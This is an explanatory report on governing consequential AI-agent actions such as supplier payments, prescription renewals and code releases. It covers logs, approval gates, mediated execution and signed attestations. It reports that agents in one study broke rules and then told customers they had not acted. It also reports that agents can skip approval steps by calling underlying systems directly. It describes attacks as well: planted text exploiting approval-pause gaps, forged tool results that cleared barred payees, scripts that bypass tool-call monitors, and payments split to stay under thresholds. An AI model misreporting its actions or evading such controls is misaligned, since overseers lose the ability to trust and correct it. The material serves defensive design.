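# Controlling consequential actions by AI agents: payments, prescription renewals and production deployments

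## What it takes to control an action by an AI agent

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model carries out a task by choosing and taking actions. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) gives a definition that fits most current products: the agent receives a task in ordinary language, and the model decides at run time which steps to take, in what order and how many. The steps may therefore differ between two runs of the same task. In older automation, such as a payroll program, the programmer wrote every step beforehand and could test each one.

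The model produces only text. To change anything in the outside world, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a function developers have made available and supplies details such as a payee, an account number and an amount. The software around the model reads the request and runs the function. To do so, it needs a credential, such as a password, an access key or a digital certificate, which the receiving system accepts as proof that the request comes from someone entitled to make it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) likewise says that the model proposes or selects an action, while the surrounding environment manages the credentials and determines whether the command runs. Anyone who wants to control an agent should therefore start with that software and with who can use the credential.

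An AI agent's action is consequential if it changes money, health, legal position or a live system outside the agent itself. Here are three invented examples. A company's agent reads a supplier's invoice for $48,000, matches it to a purchase order and instructs the bank to pay. A clinic's agent receives a patient's request for more blood-pressure tablets, looks through the record and sends a renewal to the pharmacy. A software firm's coding agent finishes a change to a booking service and releases the new code while customers are using the service. Drafting the payment or trying the code on a test machine is not a consequential action.

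Nobody can list an AI agent's actions in advance. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) gives the example of an agent that emails a summary to a counterparty. The message, with its particular recipient and wording, did not exist until the model composed it. Rules therefore have to cover kinds of action and the conditions on them.

### Taking an action back

Each of the three actions reaches a point after which the organisation can no longer simply call it off. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) calls this the commit point. After it, the tool cannot revoke the effect by itself, as when a request has captured a payment. A control can prevent an action only if it works before the commit point. After that, it can only reveal the action, and its usefulness depends on what can still be repaired.

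*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) defines the usual terms. An action is reversible if another action exactly undoes it, as deleting a file undoes creating it. It is compensable if no exact inverse exists but a further action leaves things in an acceptable state, as when a traveller cancels a booked ticket and pays a fee. It is irreversible if no compensation exists or the cost is prohibitive; the paper's example is a settled financial transaction. The scheme mirrors the "saga", a 1987 technique from database research that pairs the steps of a long transaction with compensating steps.

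Real actions fit these classes less neatly. The $48,000 payment is reversible while it is still a draft in the bank's system. Once it has settled, it is compensable in practice if it went by mistake to an honest supplier, who will probably send it back, but not if it went to a thief. The clinic can cancel the renewal until the pharmacy dispenses it, but it cannot undo a dose the patient has already taken. The software firm can reinstall the previous version in minutes, but doing so does not recover bookings that the faulty version lost. Papers disagree even about email. Zhai and colleagues class it as compensable, since the sender can follow up with a correction, whereas *Kairos* (2026) treats any effect on an outside party as irreversible once sent.

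*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets a stricter test, with three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full; the actor must be able to write that state back without another person's help; and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log can meet the first condition without meeting the other two. The booking service fails the third condition as soon as a customer loads the page.

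Waghmare and Sufi also sorted 536 agent tools into five classes and put 115 of them in the highest, which includes anything meant for delivery to outsiders. When Sufi reviewed a sample, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft. Most of his ratings were AI proposals that he approved in batches, so the figure doesn't measure accuracy, but it does suggest that a tool's class is a judgement somebody has to make and defend. A company also can't count on finding an undo function in the agent software it buys or adapts. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, found any rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

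### Four degrees of control

The weakest arrangement is logging only. The agent can use the credential to act directly, and a record remains for later review. The log can't prevent an action, but it can show on Monday that $48,000 went to the wrong account on Friday and help an investigator find out why. If the agent's own software writes the log, it shows what the software attempted, which may differ from what the bank did. If the agent can also edit the log, the log is very weak evidence.

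An alert adds a rule that notifies a person when an entry in the log looks wrong, such as a large payment to an account the company has never used. It does not stop the payment that set it off, but someone who reads it in time may be able to stop the next one or repair the damage before the harm is complete. How much time they have depends on the action. A pharmacist who gets a call about a mistaken renewal may have hours before the patient arrives, while faulty code on a busy service starts doing damage at once. An alert about a payment at three in the morning is no more useful than a log entry unless someone is awake to act on it.

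A rule check inside the agent's own software is the lowest degree of control that can prevent an action. The weakest version is an instruction to the model to check its own behaviour, which works only if the model applies it. A stronger version uses ordinary code. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) describes Progent, a system that deterministically checks every tool call against written policies on tool names and arguments. Such a check will catch a $480,000 payment before the money moves if the limit is $50,000.

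It has weaknesses, though, including one of timing that a buyer can easily miss. OpenAI warns in its agent toolkit documentation that input guardrails, which check what the user has sent, run alongside the model by default, so tools may already have run when a check triggers. Developers can make the check run first. The toolkit can also pause for human approval before a sensitive tool call, and most competing frameworks have a similar feature.

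Khan tested how well such pauses hold in six widely used open-source frameworks, including OpenAI's, using tiny workflows with no model so that only the framework could affect the result. Five of the six had an approval step that comes before the action. In all five, the pause stopped only its own branch of the work, and another action launched in the same step took effect while the reviewer was still deciding. If an agent requests approval for the $48,000 and changes the supplier's bank details in the same step, and the company has put no gate on that change, the new details are in place before anyone clicks "reject". Khan also found cancelled runs whose actions took effect after the cancellation.

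With live models driving the unmodified frameworks, 215 of 1,200 runs leaked in this way. On the more natural tasks of τ-bench, a public test for agents, the models made their changes one at a time and the gap caused no leaks, although malicious text planted in the agent's input could reliably trigger them. The defect is therefore probably rare in ordinary use, but a fraudster could exploit it by planting such text in an invoice.

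A check inside the agent's software can also miss actions, because monitors at the tool-call layer detect only those the agent declares (*Kairos*). If the payment agent can write and run scripts, and the bank key is on the same machine, a script can contact the bank without any tool call named "payment". Some facts never appear in a tool call, such as whether anyone has checked for a drug interaction, whether a software build has passed its tests and whether a licence is valid (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026, *Governing Actions, Not Agents*). A prescription renewal can name the right drug, dose and patient and still be wrong because of a laboratory result in another system.

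Under mediated execution, the strongest of the four, the agent can only propose the action. A separate component holds the credential, runs its checks and executes the action if they pass. The agent can still plan freely; in Salfeld-Nebgen's version, it gathers the evidence for its own request but has no authority to execute it. To make this effective, *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) requires the target systems to reject every credential except the broker's. The script from the previous paragraph would then fail at the bank's login. As *Kairos* points out, the component must also tell the agent when it refuses an action, or the agent will continue as if the supplier had been paid.

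Khan built an external gate of this type and tested it against the same failures. It blocked every violation measured on the six frameworks and added about a millisecond per write. These results depend on every path with an outside effect going through the gate. They are encouraging, but Khan designed both the tests and the gate.

Mediated execution can prevent any action that breaks a rule, whatever led the agent to propose it, but not a mistaken payment that satisfies every rule. Salfeld-Nebgen concedes that an agent could split a harmful goal into steps that are each legitimate, that the rules may be wrong, and that the model protects only the actions somebody has designated. In those cases the component's records can reveal the damage, much as a log would.

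The word "mediation" has no settled meaning. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) uses it for a system that observes and evaluates, and reserves "enforcement" for one that blocks or changes an action. A product that offers mediation in that sense may not stop any actions.

### An allowed payment and a completed one

Suppose the company's rules allow payments below $50,000 to approved suppliers when there is a matching purchase order, and the agent proposes to pay $48,000 into the supplier's usual account. Policy evaluation determines whether the stated rules allow that proposal. In this case they do, but no money has moved yet, and the decision alone does not determine what will move. Verified execution is evidence that the approved action, and nothing else, took effect the intended number of times. Here, it would show that exactly one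 transfer of $48,000 went to that account.

A payment can go wrong even when the policy evaluation is correct. If the bank receives the instruction but its reply gets lost, the software sends the instruction again, and the supplier is paid twice, for a total of $96,000. *Agent libOS* (2026) reviews the engineering literature on this problem and finds that guarantees about outside effects rest on explicit mechanisms of limited scope, such as a lasting record of each completed request that lets the system recognise a repeat. Agent frameworks do not always supply such a mechanism. Khan found that resuming after an approval pause in both the Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph reran earlier work, so an effect that came before the pause happened twice.

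The account number may also change between the decision and the transfer. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) distinguishes deciding that a change is allowed from giving the executing system a narrow, enforceable scope, which limits the kind of action, the resources it can affect and the time in which it can happen. For the payment, that scope would be a grant, a short-lived, single-use permission to execute one exact action. A grant to pay $48,000 to one account does not permit payment to another, but it does not show that the money arrived. To check that, the company has to compare its own record with the bank's, which accountants call reconciliation. If the purchase order is cancelled between the approval and the transfer, the company has a stale approval, one that was valid when given but no longer fits the facts.

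### The older ideas behind these controls

Most of these ideas predate AI. In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and worried that a hostile user could write a program to seize control of it. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, described a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what that user may do. The monitor must be tamper-proof, always run, and be small enough to analyse and test completely. Anderson found that one operating system of the day met none of these requirements. Testers had broken through its defences several times, it suspended its memory check during much of its own work for users, and it and its supporting software contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to test completely. By the same standard,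 a language model cannot be its own monitor because nobody can test it completely. A short program that compares a payment with a list might pass. Anderson also noted that the concept assumes reliable identification of users and protected communications.

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* turned the requirement that the monitor always run into a general design principle called complete mediation, under which the system must check every access to every object for authority. The principle also applies during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, when engineers are most tempted to skip a check. For the supplier payment, it covers the agent's payment tool, the bank's website, the overnight job that resends failed transfers and the administrator's emergency login. Khan's results for the external gate hold only under this condition, so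 an auditor with limited time would do well to look first for other routes to the bank.

Separation of duty is a principle from commerce that no one person should be able to carry out a sensitive transaction from beginning to end. David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney formalised it for computer systems in a 1987 paper comparing military and commercial security policy. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* records a meeting held in response that October. Payments offices apply the principle through dual control, where one person or system prepares a payment and a different one releases it. An agent can fill either role. Using two copies of the same model to check the same invoice would technically satisfy the rule but add little protection, because a forgery that fools one copy will probably fool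 the other.

The last idea is to separate the component that decides whether an action is allowed from the component that enforces the decision. XACML, a standard language for access rules, calls them the policy decision point and the policy enforcement point. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) applies this split to agents. A monitor intercepts the proposed action, sends a description of it to a policy engine, and releases the action only if the engine returns "allow" rather than "deny". For web requests, the monitor can add the credential itself, so the agent never needs to hold it. The split lets the company rewrite its payment rules without changing the component that holds the bank key.

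## Deciding which actions to check before execution and which only to record

### Listing and rating the actions

The first step is to list the kinds of action the agent can take, starting from its tools and credentials rather than its job description. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), also derives an agent's range of action from its tools and their permissions. An agent that controls a browser can do nearly anything a person could do with one. For each tool, the list should include what it can read, what it can change and whether the change reaches anyone outside the organization.

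Suppose the supplier-payment agent can draft payments, buy small supplies by card, pay approved suppliers up to $5,000, send large wires and change a supplier's bank details. Changing the bank details would send every later payment for that supplier to the new account, but a list of payments would leave the change out because it moves no money itself.

Each kind of action then gets five ratings:

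- **Size of harm:** the worst plausible result of one mistake, which may be far from the typical one.
- **Reversibility:** whether the organisation can restore the earlier position by itself or needs somebody else's cooperation.
- **Time:** how long an error usually goes unnoticed, compared with how long anyone can still undo it. If the company reads its bank statement once a month and a recall works only within a day or two, the payment is reversible on paper only.
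- **Third parties:** who else bears the damage. A patient or an unpaid supplier never agreed to take the risk, and the organisation may not hear about the harm.
- **Total exposure:** how much the agent could do by repeating the action until somebody noticed.

For the invented company, the results might look like this:

| Action | Harm from one mistake | Chance to undo it | Others affected | Exposure if repeated | Decision |
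|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a payment | None before release | Delete the draft | None | None | Record |
| Buy $20 of refundable supplies | $20 | Statement arrives monthly; 60 days to return goods | None | $2,000 a month | Record, with a monthly cap |
| Pay an approved supplier up to $5,000 | $5,000 | Error surfaces in weeks; recall works for days | Supplier waits for its money | Nearly $1 million | Check each payment and the running total by code |
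| Change a supplier's bank details | All later payments | Error surfaces when the supplier complains | Supplier | Every supplier on file | Check first, outside the agent |
| Send a $250,000 wire | $250,000 | A few hours at best | Depends on the purpose | Whole balance | Check first, by code and by a person |

### A test for a single action

For cases that the ratings leave open, a short calculation helps. The test and its figures are illustrative. Check the action first when:

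error rate × loss × unrecoverable share × share of errors caught > cost of checking

The left side is the average loss the check prevents each time the agent acts. For a $250,000 wire with a 0.1% error rate, if the company would permanently lose 60% of a mistaken wire and the check catches 80% of mistakes, that is 0.001 × $250,000 × 0.6 × 0.8, or $120. For a refundable $20 purchase with a 1% error rate, a 10% permanent loss and the same check, it is 1.6 cents, which is less than the cost of the time an employee needs to open the request.

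Checking takes a reviewer's time, delays actions and blocks some legitimate ones by mistake. These burdens vary enormously between kinds of check. A check by code, such as Khan's external gate, adds so little delay that it is seldom too expensive to use once built. Deciding whether to add a human reviewer is usually harder. If a person's review costs $10 and the other figures for the wire stay the same, review pays for itself on wires above about $20,800. At an error rate of 1%, the threshold falls to about $2,080.

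A company without a good figure for its agent's error rate can estimate it from supervised trials, but these have to be long. An agent with a true error rate of 0.1% has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 independent payments without a mistake, so an error-free run of that length is reasonable evidence that the rate is below 0.1%. An error-free run of 300 payments is equally good evidence only that the rate is below 1%.

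### How often agents break written rules

*The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) tested agents in a simulated retail bank with 13 tools that make changes, six that look up information and a 40-section manual. Many of the manual's rules paraphrase EU law, such as the customer's right to withdraw from a consumer loan within 14 days. Four open models of moderate size each handled 156 cases in each of five software set-ups, for a total of 3,120 episodes. The simulated customers were ordinary or impatient people, not fraudsters. The tools always worked, even for forbidden actions, and code scored the agent's actions and messages.

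Agents that were given the whole manual and made one tool call at a time broke a rule in 9.6% of episodes. That is nearly a hundred times the error rate assumed for the wire, but it would be wrong to use 9.6% in the test. Huyut deliberately placed cases just inside and just outside the limits, with loans signed 13, 14 and 15 days earlier, and real customers will present fewer of these borderline cases. He also switched off the models' extended reasoning, and stronger models may do better.

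Every agent verified the customer's identity correctly in every set-up, but about a third of the loan-withdrawal cases went wrong because the models miscounted days. A single error rate would be misleading for both tasks, so a company needs a separate rate for each kind of action on its list.

Huyut also measured how many errors a check catches. In one set-up, a second copy of the same model reviewed each proposed action and message. This cut the violation rate by a third, from 9.6% to 6.4%, well short of the 80% in the example. With the reviewer, the system used about 1.8 times as many input tokens, the units of text a model reads. The reviewer blocked something in 14% of episodes, or roughly four episodes for each violation it removed. It did not make the agents refuse more of the requests they should have granted.

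The reviewer brought no improvement on loan withdrawals, probably because it miscounted the days too. If a reviewer catches no errors, the test gives zero however large the loss, and the money is better spent on another check. Huyut recommends ordinary code for date windows and cumulative limits.

*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents that reach the right result also follow the required procedure. Seven models each handled 120 customer-service tasks in banking, healthcare and four other regulated fields, with a language model playing the customer. Of the 840 runs, 69.3% ended with the right result, but only 13.8% also met every procedural requirement. In banking, the figures were 94.3% and 5.7%. In the paper's opening example, an agent files a customer's dispute correctly but never mentions that the bank needs written confirmation, though US rules require that notice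 in such a case.

A language model did much of the marking, but harsh marking probably doesn't explain the low figure. An expert who reviewed 120 runs confirmed 95% of the procedural failures the model had reported, though the team had used those runs to refine the model's marking. A missing notice doesn't move money, so a check on amounts and accounts would miss it. Yu and colleagues also compared runs in which GPT-5.4 could submit a form itself with runs in which separate software submitted it after the customer confirmed. Excluding the rules about submission, 18.3% and 20.8% of runs respectively passed on both result and procedure, a difference that chance could explain. Removing the agent's ability to submit doesn't enforce a duty unless someone has written that duty into the check before submission.

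Error rates also change with the model and with the information it receives. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) tested eight models in simulated economies, where one rule was a position limit, which caps the size of a holding. In one setting, GPT-5.4 broke the limit in 2% of the runs in which it acted, and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini in 92%. In another setting, none of the eight models broke it. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) reports that adding an organisation's rules to the prompt, without the facts needed to apply them, reduced violations in risky cases from 95.3% to 40.7%. That is still far too many for an agent that can act alone. A company that moves its payment agent to a cheaper model should therefore rerun the trials rather than rely on the old error rate.

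### Where averages mislead

Suppose the agent can also move the company's $20 million reserve between banks, and the chance of a ruinous mistake is one in 100,000. With the same 60% and 80% as before, the test gives $96, less than for the $250,000 wire. But a company that loses most of its reserve may fail before savings on the other transfers can make up for the loss. A faulty software release nearly bankrupted the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012. Any action that could cause a larger loss than the organisation can absorb therefore needs a check before execution, even if its expected loss is small.

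*Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026) argues against combining an agent's risks into one score, in which a good rating on one dimension can offset a bad rating on another. The same objection applies to the five ratings here, so they should stay separate, and one very bad rating should be enough to require a check before execution.

Bodily harm is the clearest case where the test should not determine whether to check an action. If a clinic put a dollar value on injuries and applied the test to prescription renewals, the average loss might be a few cents per renewal because most renewals are routine. But a patient who takes the wrong dose doesn't benefit from the time the clinic saved on other patients. If a plausible mistake could seriously injure someone, the clinic should check the action before execution and use the test only to compare adequate checks.

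An average error rate also doesn't show whether errors share a cause. An agent that makes 1,000 payments a day with an error rate of 0.1% will get about one wrong each day if the errors are independent. If the errors share a cause, such as a supplier's new invoice template that the agent misreads, the company may see no errors for 999 days and 1,000 on the next. The average is the same in both cases, but staff can handle one mistaken payment a day and probably can't recover 1,000 at once.

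Some experimental evidence suggests that one action can affect the next. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) gave 13 small models queues of ten items, including refunds, with a forbidden item in seventh place. A correct earlier action could lead a model to break the rule later in the queue. Adding more agents doesn't necessarily spread the risk. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) treats agents built on the same underlying model as almost perfectly correlated and gives no credit for diversification.

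A limit on single actions also doesn't cap their total. If payments under $5,000 need no approval, an agent can make 200 payments of $4,900 and send out $980,000 without breaking the rule. This can happen by accident if a planning error splits one large bill or a loop keeps retrying a payment. A fraudster who learns the threshold can also exploit it deliberately.

The remedy is an aggregate limit, a cap on the total over a period. With a cap of $50,000 in 24 hours, the agent could make ten payments of $4,900, and the eleventh would wait for approval. The details matter:

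- The 24 hours should roll forward from each payment. If the count restarts at midnight, the agent can use the full allowance at 23:59 and again two minutes later.
- The total should include payments that the company has approved but the bank has not yet made. Otherwise several requests arriving together will each appear to fit.
- Separate caps for each payee and each agent are useful, but the company also needs one for all agents that draw on the same account.

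The component that holds the credential should keep count of the agent's actions, since the agent may lose track of them. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends escalation for a new counterparty, an unusual amount or a change in the agent's wallet permissions.

### Published schemes for sorting actions

Singapore announced the IMDA framework on 22 January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026), and the current version dates from May. It treats risk as likelihood multiplied by impact. Impact depends on factors such as access to sensitive data, the scope of the agent's actions and whether they are easy to reverse. Likelihood depends on factors such as the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task and exposure to outside systems. IMDA recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, but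 sets no numerical thresholds, so each organisation has to choose its own.

The framework describes how Dayos, a Singapore company, uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review every step. The agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets and requests for access, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. Dayos does not use the agent for the remaining 10%, which include security changes and production deployments.

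This division of labour is sensible, but Dayos's classification of password resets as fully reversible looks doubtful. The password can be changed again, but an impostor who obtains a reset can copy files within minutes, and the next audit may be two weeks away. On the time rating above, a reset would need at least an identity check first. The question about feasible review also needs care, because being hard to review doesn't make an action safer.

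The four-tier scheme comes from model risk management, which banks use to inventory, validate and monitor the models they rely on. US regulators revised their guidance on it in April 2026 but left out agentic AI, as Huyut notes, so banks have to look elsewhere for guidance on agents. In *Scalable Runtime Governance for Agentic AI in Financial Services*, Szpruch, Sudjianto and colleagues (2026) argue that many of an agent's serious failures, such as a skipped approval or unsafe use of a tool, arise while it is running, so a review of the model before deployment will miss them. Their companion page names the tiers assistive, bounded workflow, high-impact governed and critical autonomous, with controls proportionate to each tier.

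These names classify whole systems, whereas Dayos sorted individual types of request. An organisation probably needs both kinds of classification. An agent's tier can determine how much testing and monitoring it gets, but a "bounded workflow" agent may have one dangerous tool among twenty harmless ones, and a single tier would treat all the tools alike.

The two schemes differ most over what people should do. IMDA keeps human approval at important checkpoints and wants organisations to audit whether that approval still works. Szpruch and colleagues argue that agents act at machine speed and that reviewers see only a summary of what led to an action. They would have people write policies, set thresholds and examine the monitoring evidence instead of approving individual actions. They are surely right about thousands of card purchases a day, but the argument from speed is weak for a company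 that sends three large wire transfers a week. JPMorganChase lists escalation boundaries for higher-risk actions among its own practices in a response to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system.

### The case for logging only

The best argument for only logging actions is their volume. Reviewing 5,000 small requests a day would take a whole department and cost far more than the losses it could prevent. The delay can also defeat the purpose of using an agent, and people who approve requests all day tend to stop reading them (approval fatigue). IMDA itself calls continuous human oversight of every workflow impractical at scale. The test also leads to logging only for a $20 refundable purchase.

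Much of this argument is about checks by people, but code can check 5,000 payments against a set amount, a list of payees and a running total without noticeable delay. An organisation that can't afford reviewers may therefore still be able to check actions before execution. The remaining candidates for logging only are actions that are small even in total, that the organisation itself can reverse and that have no serious effects on others. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* is similarly strict. Its five-level scheme lets an agent run with only after-the-fact audit and review of exceptions if the organisation fully understands the domain and the risk of catastrophe is low.

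Occasional log reviews can also miss fairly common errors. If an agent makes errors in 1% of its actions and a reviewer checks 50 random entries every two weeks, each sample has about a 39% chance of containing at least one error, so the problem could easily go unnoticed for a month. A rule that flags unusual entries will do better than a random sample if somebody knows in advance what unusual entries look like.

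Reviewers should also audit the list of executed actions. Many call centres review conversations instead, but an agent can misreport what it did. In 26% of the episodes in which Huyut's agents broke a rule, they then told the customer that they had not taken the action. Typically, the agent processed a late loan withdrawal and, when the customer pleaded for an exception, replied that it could not make one. Anyone who read only the conversation would have recorded a correct refusal. The exact share is uncertain because language models labelled the episodes and the customer's scripted second message may have invited the denial.

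### Paying for losses instead of preventing them

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes an Agentic Risk Standard, which arranges in advance for somebody to pay for the errors that get through. The paper argues that no safeguard can reduce failures to zero because language models are inherently unpredictable, and that other trades have long operated with such risks. For example, builders post performance bonds and doctors carry liability insurance.

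Under the standard, the user and the agent's provider first sign an agreement that defines success and failure. If only the provider's fee is at risk, a third party holds it in escrow until an evaluator confirms that the work is done. If the agent needs the user's money before anyone can judge the result, an underwriter may offer cover for a premium and can require the provider to post collateral. After a covered failure, the provider forfeits collateral and the underwriter reimburses the user up to an agreed limit. In the paper's example, a user pays a $2 fee to have $10 changed into Canadian dollars. The premium is 20 cents and the collateral is $1. If the provider refuses to post collateral, the user can still go ahead without cover.

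In the paper's model, a user buys cover when the expected loss exceeds the premium, much as an action is worth checking under the earlier test when the loss the check prevents exceeds its cost. Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs with an average failure rate of 15%. When the underwriter charged only the loss it expected, users lost 61% less than without cover, but the underwriter became insolvent. At a 100% markup, the underwriter stayed solvent, but only 13% of users bought cover and users lost only 24% less. When the team varied the underwriter's accuracy, users' losses fell most, by up to 91%, in runs where the underwriter badly underestimated the risk and was losing its capital.

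Hua and colleagues concede that estimating risk is the bottleneck and that some harms, such as loss of privacy, have no agreed price. A payout also would not undo an injury to a patient. In their simulation, each job fails independently. But if many insured agents share a model that starts misreading the same kind of invoice, the claims will arrive together, which is when an underwriter is most likely to fail.

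The standard also relies partly on prevention. It releases no money until the required people or systems have signed, and if an assistant agent is acting for the user, either the user or the underwriter must also sign. In the simulation, collateral requirements kept some risky jobs from going ahead, and failures fell by 12% to 23%, depending on the markup.

Insurance makes most sense for the losses that remain after a check. Using the earlier figures, the expected unrecoverable loss on the $250,000 wire is $150, and a check reduces it to $30. An underwriter with a 30% markup would charge $195 to insure the unchecked wire and $39 to insure the checked one. If the check costs $10, checking and insuring together cost $49, about a quarter of the price of insurance alone.

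## Building the check, from proposed action to permission to execute

The $48,000 supplier payment is large and hard to recover, so it needs a check before the money moves. The design below uses mediated execution, in which a program called the gate holds the bank credential and pays only if independently confirmed facts satisfy a written rule.

FINOS's *Agent Action Authorization Bypass*, an entry in a catalogue of AI risks from a foundation for open-source software in finance, describes what can happen without such a gate. An agent built to look up account balances may discover a payment function and call it, if nobody has restricted which functions its credential gives access to. An agent can also skip approval steps that are built into employees' screens, because it calls the underlying systems directly. If a company enforces its two-signature rule only in the clerks' payment form, its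 agent can make a payment without those signatures. The entry gives scenarios rather than reported incidents, but it rightly lists weak checking of business rules in the underlying systems as a risk factor.

### From the declared payment to the decision

In Salfeld-Nebgen's design, published in June 2026, the agent acts as a courier that carries signed evidence from other systems to the gate.

The agent first declares the exact action, here a payment of $48,000 to the supplier's account ending 4417 for invoice 7731. The gate returns an intent identifier, which is a random number that identifies this request, and a list of the attestations it requires. An attestation is a signed statement by an independent source that a fact needed for the action is true. Because the agent reads the list for each request, the company can add a requirement without changing the agent.

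For this payment, the list might look as follows. The validity periods are illustrative.

| Source | Fact it attests | What could go wrong without it | Valid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase ledger | Invoice 7731 is open, and the company owes this supplier $48,000 | The invoice is forged, or the company has already paid it | 10 minutes |
| Supplier file | The account ending 4417 belongs to this supplier and has not changed for 90 days | A thief has put another account number on the invoice | 10 minutes |
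| Sanctions screening service | The supplier matches no name on the current lists | The company pays someone it may not legally pay | 1 hour |

Each source signs its statement with a private key that no other party holds. The gate has the matching public keys and can detect any change to a statement. One signature covers the source's name, the facts, the intent identifier and the expiry time, so nobody can attach last month's "invoice open" statement to a new request or extend its expiry time. The agent can withhold a statement, which leads to a refusal, but it can't forge one.

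Letting the agent report the facts itself would be simpler, but the decision may then rest on information produced by the model it is supposed to control. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out this flaw in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 works.

Attackers can forge a verification result by typing text that looks like a tool's output. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) replayed 4,371 attacks against 14 models. People had written the attacks in a public contest to trick a simulated bank's payment agent. In 103 of them, the attacker had typed a fake result from the bank's payee verification tool, showing the recipient as cleared. Three of the contest's policies allowed some payees and barred the rest. Under those policies, with nothing between the model and the payment tool, 140 replays ended in a payment to a barred recipient, and 112 of those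 used forged results. Typed text carries no valid signature, so a gate that requires signed attestations would ignore it.

When the agent hands in its evidence, the gate confirms that every signature comes from a registered source, that every statement carries the right intent identifier, that none has expired and that none is missing. Only then does it put the facts together and apply the rule. For this payment the rule could be:

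```
Permit the payment only if
  the invoice is open
  and the amount equals the amount owed
  and the payee's account matches the supplier file
  and that account has not changed for 90 days
  and the sanctions screening is clear
  and the amount is no more than $50,000
  and the 24-hour total stays within its cap.
Otherwise refuse.
```

The last line applies to every case that nobody anticipated. If the screening service returns an error or a blank, the payment does not meet the condition and the gate refuses it. A rule to pay unless it finds a problem would treat a failed screening as a clean one. Saltzer and Schroeder used the term "fail-safe defaults" for the principle of refusing unless the conditions for permission are met.

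The rule is ordinary code, so the same facts always lead to the same decision, and the company can test it on past payments first. Some conditions, such as an early-payment discount, need a calculation. Salfeld-Nebgen would let the agent do it if the agent can prove, through secure hardware or a cryptographic method, that it ran approved code. For a discount, it's easier to have the gate do the calculation.

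If the rule permits the payment, the gate either makes it or gives the agent a signed grant. Making the payment at the gate keeps the bank credential in one place. A signed grant works only if the bank, or a program in front of it, can verify the grant. Grants also need safeguards against reuse and later changes, which the next section covers. For a company paying through an ordinary bank connection, the gate should make the payment itself.

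The gate then records the request, the evidence and the decision in a tamper-evident log. Each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the entries before it, so if someone altered the record of the $48,000 payment, the later fingerprints would no longer match. Whoever controls the log could still rebuild it from the altered entry onwards. To guard against that, the company can regularly send the latest fingerprint to somebody outside, such as an auditor. An auditor with the public keys can also verify the signatures and rerun the rule to see whether it gives the same decision.

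A completed action also produces a signed receipt, which the rule for a later action can require. For example, the company could refuse to pay the second instalment of a contract without a receipt for the first.

### The software-release example and its evidence

Salfeld-Nebgen illustrates the design with a software release. Separate services for testing, code review and security scanning attest to their results. The gate permits the release only if the tests passed and covered at least 80% of the code, at least two reviewers approved, no review comments remain open, and the scan found no critical or high-severity vulnerabilities.

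The test attestation printed in the example contains the result, coverage, source, intent identifier and expiry time, but not the version of the code tested. Unless the testing service looks up the version from the identifier, an agent could obtain a pass for one version and release another. Anyone copying the example should close this gap. The same mistake is easy to make with payments. A signed statement that "the invoice is open" gives little assurance if it omits the invoice number, amount and payee.

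The design is a proof of concept, with code that has been public since May 2026. The paper contains no field results, so it does not show how many bad actions such a gate would stop, how many good ones it would hold up, or how long a request would take. However, the design's main parts are well understood, since signed statements, fixed rules and tamper-evident logs have long been used elsewhere. The uncertainty is mostly about whether a company can get its ledger, supplier file and screening service to produce good attestations at an acceptable cost.

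### Custody of the bank credential

Many companies will add the gate to an agent that already has a bank credential in its settings. They need to cancel that credential at the bank and issue a new one for the gate. Deleting the agent's copy isn't enough, because other copies may remain in backups, in logs and on developers' laptops.

The new credential should grant as few permissions as possible. If the bank supports these restrictions, the credential should allow only payments from one account, up to $50,000 each, and no changes to users or limits. The company should then review these permissions regularly, since FINOS also lists permissions that expand over time without review as a risk factor.

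The gate should run on a machine that the agent can't log in to, under administrators who don't run the agent. Anyone who can reset the credential, install new software on the gate or restore it from a backup has nearly as much power as someone who knows the password. Organisation charts rarely show these powers, so the company needs a method for finding them.

### Testing who can make the payment happen

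*Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (Wu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) presents an authority-decomposition framework. The analyst starts with a single action and lists every power that contributes to it, including the power to propose it, authorise it, supply the credentials and execute it. The list also includes powers outside the normal workflow, such as changing the rule, installing updates and recovering lost passwords. The analyst then assigns each power to a trust domain, which is everything that one party controls or that one break-in would compromise. Two servers with the same administrator therefore belong to one domain.

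The test is whether any one domain can cause the action alone. In the paper's notation, each route *w* to the action requires a set of domains Req(*w*), and a group of domains *X* can cause the action if Req(*w*) ⊆ *X* for at least one route.

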